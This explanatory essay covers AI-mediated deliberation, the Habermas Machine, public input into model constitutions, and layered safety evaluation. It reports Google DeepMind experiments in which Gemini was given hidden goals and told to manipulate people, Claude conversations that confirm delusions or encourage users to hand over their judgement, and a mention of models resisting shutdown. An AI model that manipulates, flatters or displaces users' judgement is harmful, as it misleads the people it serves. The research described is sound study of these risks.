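The rankings replace the scores of the 2022 system and record only which statements a person prefers to others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, explains that one person's 6 out of 7 may not mean the same as another's, and that people could gain influence over an average by exaggerating their scores.

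In an invented vote on the voting age, the choices are lowering it to 16 (statement A), keeping it at 18 and teaching more politics in schools (B), and trying 16 in local elections first (C).

| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | A | C | B |
| Persons 3 and 4 | B | C | A |
| Person 5 | C | A | B |

The rule compares the statements two at a time. C beats A 3–2, with support from Persons 3, 4 and 5, and beats B 3–2, with support from Persons 1, 2 and 5. So C wins, although only one person put it first. If everyone had voted for a single favourite, C would have come last.

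Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If Persons 1 and 2 change their order to A, B, C, then A beats B by 3–2, B beats C by 4–1 and C beats A by 3–2, so every statement has lost to another. The machine handles this with the Schulze method, which also counts indirect wins. C has an indirect win over B, because C beat A and A beat B. An indirect win is as strong as the narrowest win in its chain, here 3–2. B's direct 4–1 win over C is stronger, so C drops out. A's direct win over B and B's indirect win over A are both 3–2, so A and B need a tie-break.

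In larger groups, one win in the circle is often narrower than the others. If seven people produced a circle of 5–2, 5–2 and 4–3 wins, the method would in effect ignore the 4–3 result and choose the statement that lost that comparison.

The Schulze method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all 16. Tessler and colleagues tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election mattered most for producing statements that people endorsed.

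### What the experiments found

The studies had 5,734 participants in total. The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups, with one randomly chosen member of each group acting as mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Professional mediators might have done better. The test also covered only first drafts, so it doesn't show how well a human mediator could revise a statement in response to the group's criticism.

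The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

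Criticism improved the statements. Participants chose the revised version 64 to 68% of the time. People may like a text better just because they worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the model received them for only some of the revisions. Groups preferred the revisions that used their criticisms.

The researchers measured division by taking the percentage of a group on one side of a question and subtracting the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60, and a group split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average, roughly the change if one member of a five-person group joined the majority in one discussion out of five. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

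According to the paper's summary, views did not converge when participants "directly exchanged views, unmediated". In that experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's written opinions but couldn't reply to them. The result shows that a mediator's statement brings views closer together than reading a set of opinions does, but the experiment didn't compare mediation with conversation. The mediator may not have to be a machine, since views converged in a similar way when human mediators wrote the preferred statement.

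The revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the minority's share of the group. The researchers measured this with software that places a piece of writing on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

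Most participants came from an online recruitment site. To test a more representative sample, DeepMind and the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. The group met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Their views shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

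| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Stronger |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Stronger |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Views on Brexit didn't move. The event also lacked an important part of a real citizens' assembly, since participants heard no experts and had no time set aside to learn the facts. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief can easily end up endorsing a well-written statement of it.

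### Is it deliberation if nobody talks?

Two people could use the Habermas Machine to agree on immigration without learning that the other exists. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this isn't deliberation. Sætra thinks the machine removes the arguments and emotional reactions that help people understand one another's values. Sætra also points out that DeepMind measured agreement but not whether participants came to respect or trust people on the other side.

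Palomo Hernández notes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that participants write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone. They never have to defend a position against a challenge or answer another person's reasons. The machine takes people's preferences as given and searches for wording that satisfies those preferences, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be.

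Palomo Hernández also thinks DeepMind misread Habermas, who required people in a debate to be open to agreement but did not make agreement the goal. A real debate can end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. That outcome would be a failure for a machine trained to maximise endorsement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more favourable to using AI but also questions what kind of agreement such a system produces.

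Tessler and colleagues reply that people can find common ground without sharing a single opinion. They may endorse a statement that records agreement on one point and disagreement on another as a fair account of where they stand. The paper adds that privacy prevents confident speakers from dominating and may make people more honest, since nobody can judge them. In surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues accept that the method loses some of the trust and empathy of meeting in person, and say it is an open question whether a good proposal needs them.

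The critics are right to object to the word "deliberation", because the procedure involves no exchange between participants, which most people would consider essential. The experiments don't show that the machine can replace that exchange, but they do support the narrower use of writing first drafts. Many committees need an acceptable first draft, and a human facilitator could edit the machine's version and bring it to a meeting, as Tessler and colleagues suggest.

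Another option is to use AI before the conversation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before their groups deliberated, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own thinking without steering them towards an answer. Discussions after the chatbot session scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than discussions without preparation, and 0.27 higher than those after unaided reflection. These effects are modest, but the gain was largest in groups that disagreed. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for those on the other side, which is close to what Sætra wanted DeepMind to measure.

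### Do bland statements win?

A statement such as "we believe that safety and freedom both matter" could win everyone's approval without resolving any disagreement. Evidence from small groups mostly suggests that the Habermas Machine avoids this problem. Outside raters found its statements more informative than the human ones, and its users endorsed texts of more than 100 words on specific policies. But the system's design favors leaving out anything that might lose a vote, and this pressure grows with the number of voters.

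Tessler and colleagues concede that simply enlarging the groups and maximising endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They also point out that people would struggle to check a statement based on 1,000 opinions, and might not notice if the model had made some of them up.

Their main suggestion is to build agreement in stages. A town could divide 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then find common ground among ten tables at a time, and then among the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. But each stage could lose some detail. If 100 residents share an unusual objection and the town spreads them evenly, each table will have only one of them. The table statements may mention the objection, but it could disappear by the final one. DeepMind's published experiments stopped at groups of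 five, so they can't show how much detail would survive.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) gives some reason for concern, although the language-model agents in its experiments joined groups as members, not as mediators. Under some conditions, people resisted the AI's wording less and the groups reached strong agreement, but on wording that was more abstract and contained less information. To an outsider, the result could look just like an agreement that people had reached by themselves.

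### Who could steer the result?

Whoever runs such a system chooses the questions, the training data, the voting rule and the instructions to the model. Each choice can change the outcome without changing anyone's vote. For example, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that an operator could instruct the same machine to bring out disagreements instead of consensus. A government that wanted to show public support for a policy would tell the model to look for consensus, while its opponents would tell it to bring out disagreements.

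The questions are the easiest part to control. In DeepMind's experiments, researchers gave a language model example questions, had it write more, and then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this gave the model and its designers control of the political agenda, and notes that the examples asked about horoscopes but not about regulating big technology companies. A group could bring its own questions, so this is more a fault of the experiments than of the machine, as Palomo Hernández partly acknowledges.

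Bias in the predicted votes would be harder to see. If the reward model predicts one participant's preferences badly, that person's vote in the simulated election will be wrong. Tessler and colleagues warn that this could happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. Participants vote themselves afterwards, but only on the statements selected in the simulation.

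DeepMind looked for signs that biased statements had moved people's opinions in the citizens' assembly and found no significant link, but with 200 participants it could have missed a modest effect. Four of the five shifts in opinion were towards positions usually associated with the left. A left-leaning model might explain this, but people might also have become more sympathetic after thinking about prisoners and asylum seekers. A group that discussed the same questions without the machine would have helped separate these explanations.

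The test also looked for accidental bias, not deliberate manipulation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes how, when an AI system alters people's messages to one another, a bias in the system can grow as they exchange views, because each person responds to messages the system has already tilted. The Habermas Machine runs for only two rounds, which limits this effect, but a permanent version on a social network would not have that limit. People might also be slow to notice. Sætra worries that they will examine a statement less carefully if they think its author is neutral.

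Participants can also try to steer the result. In the voting-age example, Persons 1 and 2 prefer A, which would lose to the compromise, C. If they pretend to like C least, they create the circle described above and turn A's defeat into a tie. This is risky because the tie-break could choose B, which they actually like least. The real system is harder to predict because it infers rankings from people's writing, but someone who used it often could learn which exaggerations work. Tessler and colleagues call for more research on this and admit that they don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the stakes were real.

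To guard against biased predictions, the paper proposes showing each participant the model's prediction of their vote and letting them correct it. This would make mistakes visible, but the system would lose some of the speed that makes it attractive. It also wouldn't stop an operator from choosing a loaded question. The paper leaves open who should train and run a public version.

Palomo Hernández suspects that Google benefits from the research as advertising, because a socially useful AI makes regulation seem less urgent. This is a guess about motives, but it is a good reason for outside researchers to repeat the experiments. DeepMind has made that easier by publishing its questions and participants' responses. Nobody outside the company seems to have replicated the main result so far, and there is no sign that the company has put the machine to public use.

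Other researchers have since taken up the idea. Tessler and colleagues describe early signs that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that reading and writing still take too much of participants' time. Participants would not even need to do the private writing that the Habermas Machine requires.

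### Public input into the models themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI used public input for a different purpose in 2023, asking people how AI models should behave. In Anthropic's project, Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran it on Polis, a website that groups people by their votes and identifies statements with support across the groups. Participants could read and judge what others had written, which users of the Habermas Machine can't, but they didn't hold a conversation either.

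Anthropic turned the popular proposals into a constitution, its name for the written principles it uses to train a model. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution its staff had written. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the staff's version, and did about as well in language and mathematics. But the exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

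OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways to consult the public. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build on their work. In August 2025 the company published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people in different countries. OpenAI compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two differed.

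Public input therefore had a traceable effect at both companies, whereas the Habermas Machine has had none on any public decision. But the companies chose what to ask and which answers to adopt, and nothing obliged them to accept a result they disliked. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's programme in 2023, now calls for a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development that would be independent of both the labs and national governments (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026).

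## How can a company test for harm to people and society before release?

A company can measure some of this harm before release by having people use a model in controlled experiments. It has to rely mostly on forecasts to assess effects on whole institutions, such as the news media or the job market. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a method that includes both experiments and forecasts, and Google DeepMind has used part of it in deciding whether to release its Gemini models.

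The method grew out of a list of possible harms. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), whose lead author was DeepMind's Laura Weidinger, sorted the risks into six areas. Listing harms early was meant to let developers deal with some of them before anyone got hurt. But a developer who knows that a chatbot might mislead people still needs a way to measure how often it does.

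### False information at three layers

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed testing for each harm at three layers. The capability layer covers the model, including its answers and training data. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the model. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. The approach comes from safety engineers, who learned that checking each component separately doesn't show whether a complex system is safe once people operate it.

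The main example is false information. At the capability layer, researchers can use TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and count the model's false answers. The test is quick and cheap, but false output does little damage if nobody believes it. For example, a realistic video of a cat scuba diving will mislead very few people.

At the human interaction layer, researchers can ask people what they believe, show them the model's output, and ask again. Experiments with people can also reveal problems with a remedy. For example, labelling some stories as fake can make people trust unlabelled stories more.

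Tests at the systemic impact layer take longer. Researchers can survey a population's trust in the news over several years, or measure how much false material people see. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study of fake news in the United States that used nationally representative data on what people viewed on phones, computers and television. The results depend partly on things outside the model, such as whether a country has trusted fact-checkers.

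Tests at different layers can produce different results for the same model. Suppose model A gives 10 false answers in every 100, but sounds so unsure that users believe only one of them. Model B gives 4 false answers in every 100, but sounds so confident that users believe three. Model B does better on the capability test, yet leaves its users with three times as many false beliefs. The effect on society would also depend on how many people use each model and how often they repeat its false answers to others.

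### What the existing tests covered

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety tests that researchers had applied to generative AI. Of these tests, 85.6% were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer, according to a summary in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023). *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a fuller version of the survey, covered more than 200 tests published between January 2018 and December 2023.

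Most of the tests covered only text. The survey found four for audio and none for video, although AI systems could already produce convincing voices and music. It found 95 tests for unfair representation and toxic content, but few for malicious use, loss of personal autonomy, or social and environmental damage.

Even the well-covered areas had large gaps. Of the 95 tests for representation and toxicity, 23% measured bias by checking whether a model linked certain jobs with men or women. Two of the best-known, Winogender and WinoBias, began as tests of whether a program could work out whom a pronoun referred to. Other researchers reused them to measure social bias in general, and later tests of image generators took the same narrow approach. These tests don't measure whether a model treats people badly because of their age or religion.

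This pattern arises partly because a developer can run an automated test repeatedly during training to see whether a model is improving, whereas an experiment with people needs participants, an ethics review and much more time. Another reason is that outsiders can send prompts to a company's model but usually can't inspect its training data.

The survey is about three years old, covered only English-language publications, and counted tests without assessing their quality or how often companies used them. Still, the gap between 85.6% and 5.3% is too large for a few missing studies to explain. Strauss and colleagues later found a similar shortage of research on AI products in use.

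In 2024 the team's work moved from chatbots to AI systems that plan and act for a user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by DeepMind's Iason Gabriel, treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant can fail by serving one of them at another's expense, for example by reserving every restaurant table in town for its user. A test that measured only user satisfaction would miss this kind of failure.

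### Testing manipulation on people

Google DeepMind's most substantial tests at the human interaction layer are about manipulation. It published the first results with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) fully describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Weidinger is one of the paper's two senior authors.

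Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger or inventing a deadline. They count the attempt as a harm in itself, because it disrespects the person's right to decide, and any bad decision that follows as a separate harm. They therefore measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

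Each participant considered a question in one of three subjects:

- In public policy, they said how far they supported a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one.
- In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works quickly but often leaves people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

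The researchers then split the participants at random into three groups. One group read a set of cards that favoured one side. A second talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side, but instructions not to deceive them or make up facts. A third talked to a version with the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

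Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could use part of their expected participation bonus to act on it, by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen funds or paying for a trial of their supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements didn't exist, and the researchers explained this at the end.

The table shows how many people in each group changed sides and how many committed money, calculated from the study's published counts. The figures for changing sides include only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

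| Result | Read cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on an investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effect in finance, where both versions changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to risk their money. In public policy it changed opinions, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version instructed to manipulate changed significantly more minds than the cards. The health cards, which looked like reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive, and participants found Gemini repetitive and less helpful here, possibly because of its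 safety training.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of manipulation. The study had no group that talked to an AI with no side to promote, or to a human persuader. A conversation lets people ask questions and think about their answers, which might change more minds than six cards even if the other party is honest. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the finance result, and they call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

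The comparison between the two versions of Gemini, one instructed to manipulate and one given only a hidden goal, is more informative. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the second. Yet about the same share of people changed their minds on policy with each version. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while blaming another group was correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference.

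This is good evidence for testing at more than one layer. Developers can automate counting manipulative phrases, but here the count was a poor guide to the effect on people. Simulated users weren't a good substitute either. When a language model played the participant, the rates of manipulative replies rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, more than double the rates with real people.

Another language model did the counting, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, so the counts were uncertain too.

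Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tested only Americans could badly misjudge a model's effect on Indian users. The experiments measured beliefs straight after the conversation and involved small sums of money, so they provide little evidence about lasting effects or about effects on someone who talks to the same chatbot every night.

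### What release decisions use

The manipulation tests matter for release because of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) says the level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still includes the category.

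Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the new level to Gemini 3 Pro. The model influenced people more than a comparison without generative AI did, but not significantly more than earlier models, and it stayed below the alert threshold for the critical level. It also didn't reach the critical level in any other risk area, and the company judged it acceptable to release.

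When assessing the risk of biological weapons, Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. The trial used an older Gemini model, but it tested whether a model's advice helps novices in the laboratory, which a written exam cannot measure.

In making its decision, the company considered effects on society only as forecasts. For cyberattacks, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost, to estimate how much AI might reduce those costs. For AI that speeds up AI research, it listed economic and geopolitical instability among the dangers but made no numerical estimate because there was no historical data. None of the framework's risk areas covers job losses or the slow decline of trust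 in the news.

The release decision for Gemini 3 Pro used capability tests in most risk areas, experiments with people in two, and forecasts of effects on society rather than measurements. This is a real change from when nearly all safety tests examined only the model's output. It is less clear how much the 2023 paper contributed to the change. Weidinger helped lead the manipulation study, which links it directly to the paper, but the company based its analysis of manipulation risk on a separate 2024 paper by other DeepMind researchers and colleagues.

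The new tests have had limited power so far. Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and may change it. The framework considers only the outcomes of manipulation, so a model that constantly tried but failed to make users feel guilty could pass. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that evaluations must have real consequences, including delaying or stopping a release. There seems to be no public case of a manipulation result delaying or stopping a release at Google.

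Google's reporting has also been uneven. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, its name for a system card, in apparent breach of its promises to governments. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to testing ethics and content safety. Under the framework, an updated model needs a new risk assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs much better. That is reasonable for small updates, but a change in a chatbot's tone could make it more manipulative without raising its score on any ability test.

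Other companies have started to report on harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it, and Akbulut and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta refer to it or to related problems in their safety documents. There is no common test yet, so readers can't use these documents to compare different companies' models.

### Can anyone test effects on society in advance?

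A serious objection to including harm to society in a release test is that the harm appears too late and nobody can attribute it to one product. For example, trust in the news might fall after hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot for years, but not after a few hundred try one in an experiment. By the time it fell, users would also have used rival chatbots, social media and search engines.

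Weidinger and colleagues agree that researchers can measure such effects directly only after release, but they argue that a company can still learn something useful beforehand. It can compare a model's abilities with the tasks that make up different jobs, or study what happened when a similar technology spread. It can also release the model in stages, starting with a single hospital or business. In a pilot like this, researchers can give the tool to some workers and not others, and compare the results.

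Pilots work best for effects that stay within one organisation. A newspaper that pilots an AI tool that doubles the number of articles it can publish might gain readers. But if every newspaper gets the tool, they can't all gain readers, because people have only so much time to read. Even if the pilot correctly measured the benefit to one newspaper, it would wrongly predict the effect on the industry. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

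Weidinger and colleagues' best answer to the problem of blame is to compare places where access differs. One study they cite compared activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with more and less access to ChatGPT. If activity falls further where ChatGPT is available, the chatbot is a likely cause. But this comparison becomes harder as similar chatbots become available almost everywhere. They also concede that some harms are hard to trace even in hindsight, and give the example of social media and eating disorders among teenagers.

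The objection therefore shows that a company can't certify a model as safe for society before release, but it doesn't justify ignoring effects on society when deciding whether to release it. Companies already use rough forecasts of cyberattacks to make release decisions, and a forecast about jobs or public trust can be useful even if it is no more precise. A regulator can also set a rule for all chatbots without knowing which one caused a problem.

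Dividing up the testing is harder. Weidinger and colleagues give developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and companies that build products the main responsibility for testing with users. They think governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study effects on society. But the companies running the products may have the only usage data, and unless they share it, the outside groups mainly responsible for studying those effects will have some of the weakest evidence.

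Finally, Weidinger and colleagues recommend continuing to test after release. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws a similar lesson from aerospace and drug development, where tests have to reflect real-world performance and improve over time. A design usually becomes harder to change as more is learned about its effects. This is less of a problem for software, because a company can update or withdraw it. But an update can't undo some harms, such as the closure of a local newspaper, so a company also needs to notice harm early. This is one reason to study users' conversations after release.

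## What do companies learn from their users' conversations?

Companies can learn how people use a model, how it answers, and how often conversations become worrying. They learn much less about what happens to users afterwards. Anthropic has published several studies of its users' conversations, and OpenAI has combined this kind of research with an experiment.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic's staff couldn't read millions of conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a tool that has Claude do the reading. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It works roughly like this:

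1. Researchers write questions, such as "What task is the user working on?" Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample, leaving out private details.
2. The tool adds up the answers to multiple-choice questions. It turns each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. It drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users.
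4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.
6. Researchers see the titles, descriptions and totals, but not the conversations.

For example, one person in a public collection of chats asked for a caption for a video about marketing small businesses. The tool put this request in a group called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", within a broader category on digital marketing.

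Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. They tested the tool on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, but only 84% of those in a second set about harmful topics.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes one outside test of the privacy protections. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results. They failed, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source program.

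The promise that staff see only totals applies only to research. When Anthropic uses the tool to look for people who break its rules, it turns off the minimum group size, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

### What a minimum group size can hide

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A sample of 250,000 should contain about 25 cases. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from this kind of tool, gives the example of dropping any group with fewer than 50 conversations. Researchers might then never see the 25 cases. The tool could also merge them with another small group under a vaguer title.

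A lower minimum wouldn't fully solve this. If Claude described the same harm in different ways, the 25 cases could end up in several groups, each mostly about something else.

A larger sample helps, since 1.5 million conversations should contain about 150 cases. Researchers can also ask directly about a harm they suspect and group only the conversations in which Claude finds it. But then they have to know what to look for, and much of the tool's appeal comes from finding problems nobody expected.

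### The values in Claude's answers

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied what Claude treats as important when a question has no single right answer. They sampled 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. Claude then listed the values each reply stated or implied. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and the reply suggested reshaping the role, the reply might count as valuing "personal agency".

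The researchers found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each in about 23% of conversations, and transparency, in 17%. Other values, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, depended on the subject. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3% of conversations, mostly when someone wanted harmful or explicit material.

When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same values itself about 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a suitable response or flattery.

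Claude may also be inclined to see its own replies as helpful. Human reviewers judged that the values Claude listed fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, which is good evidence that Claude wasn't inventing them, but weaker evidence that it noticed every value it should have, including unattractive ones.

### Emotional support, and what a trial can add

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9% were emotional or personal exchanges, such as counselling, coaching or relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In supportive conversations, Claude pushed back less than 10% of the time, usually to protect the user, for instance when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice.

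The researchers also looked for conversations that made people feel worse and worse. They compared the tone of each user's first three messages with that of the last three, and found that the tone usually became slightly more positive.

This is only weak evidence that the conversations helped. People often start by describing a problem, so their later messages may sound more cheerful whatever Claude says. A better mood isn't always a good sign either, since someone who believes they are a prophet might be delighted when a chatbot agrees. Anthropic left delusions out of this study.

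OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied similar questions in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the cues. Anthropic's study counted conversations rather than users, so it couldn't show whether a few users depended heavily on Claude.

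Phang and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT in different settings for 28 days. The researchers paid particular attention to its voice mode.

A randomized trial can separate causes that look the same in conversation logs. Suppose the logs show that people who talk to ChatGPT aloud sound lonelier than people who type. Using voice might make people lonelier, or lonely people might prefer voice. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by randomly assigning people to talk or type, just as Anthropic randomly assigned models in Project Deal.

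Researchers can also question participants before and after a trial, including about their lives outside the chats, while logs contain only what people chose to tell the chatbot.

The effects of voice were mixed and varied with how people felt at the start and how long they used ChatGPT in total. The result about time is harder to interpret if participants chose how long to talk, because unhappy people may have talked for longer.

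Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 2,000, a trial with 1,000 people would probably miss it, while millions of logged conversations could contain many cases. Companies therefore need logs to measure how common a problem is and trials to test whether the chatbot causes it.

### When users hand over their judgement

The most worrying results come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studies disempowerment. The paper defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to judgements that don't reflect their own values, or leads them to act against those values.

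A transcript rarely reveals a person's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. A small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

The table gives the rates of severe cases that Anthropic published, with the number of cases to expect in samples of two sizes.

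| Severe potential for | Example | Rate | Cases in 250,000 | Cases in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 192 | 1,154 |
| Distorted values | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 119 | 714 |
| Distorted actions | A user leaves many decisions to Claude in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 42 | 250 |

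With a minimum group size of 50, a sample of 250,000 could have hidden the severe cases of distorted actions completely.

The risk of disempowerment was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for it, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Users generally took an active part, repeatedly asking questions such as "what should I do?" and accepting the answers.

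Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,000, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. In about 1 in 5,600, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely minimum, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to tell it. But mistakes by the rating model could make the figures too high. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That is a lenient standard, since a rating of "mild" would pass if the human had chosen "none" or "moderate".

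When a harm is rare, even a small error rate can distort estimates of how often it occurs. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

A company might find this problem hard to fix, because training its models to earn good ratings could make it worse. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs.

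Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 invented prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, the model's scores did little to encourage or discourage that behaviour.

In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharpest rise, but people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users may also have had fewer other reasons to leave a rating as models made fewer simple mistakes.

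### How closely people supervise agents

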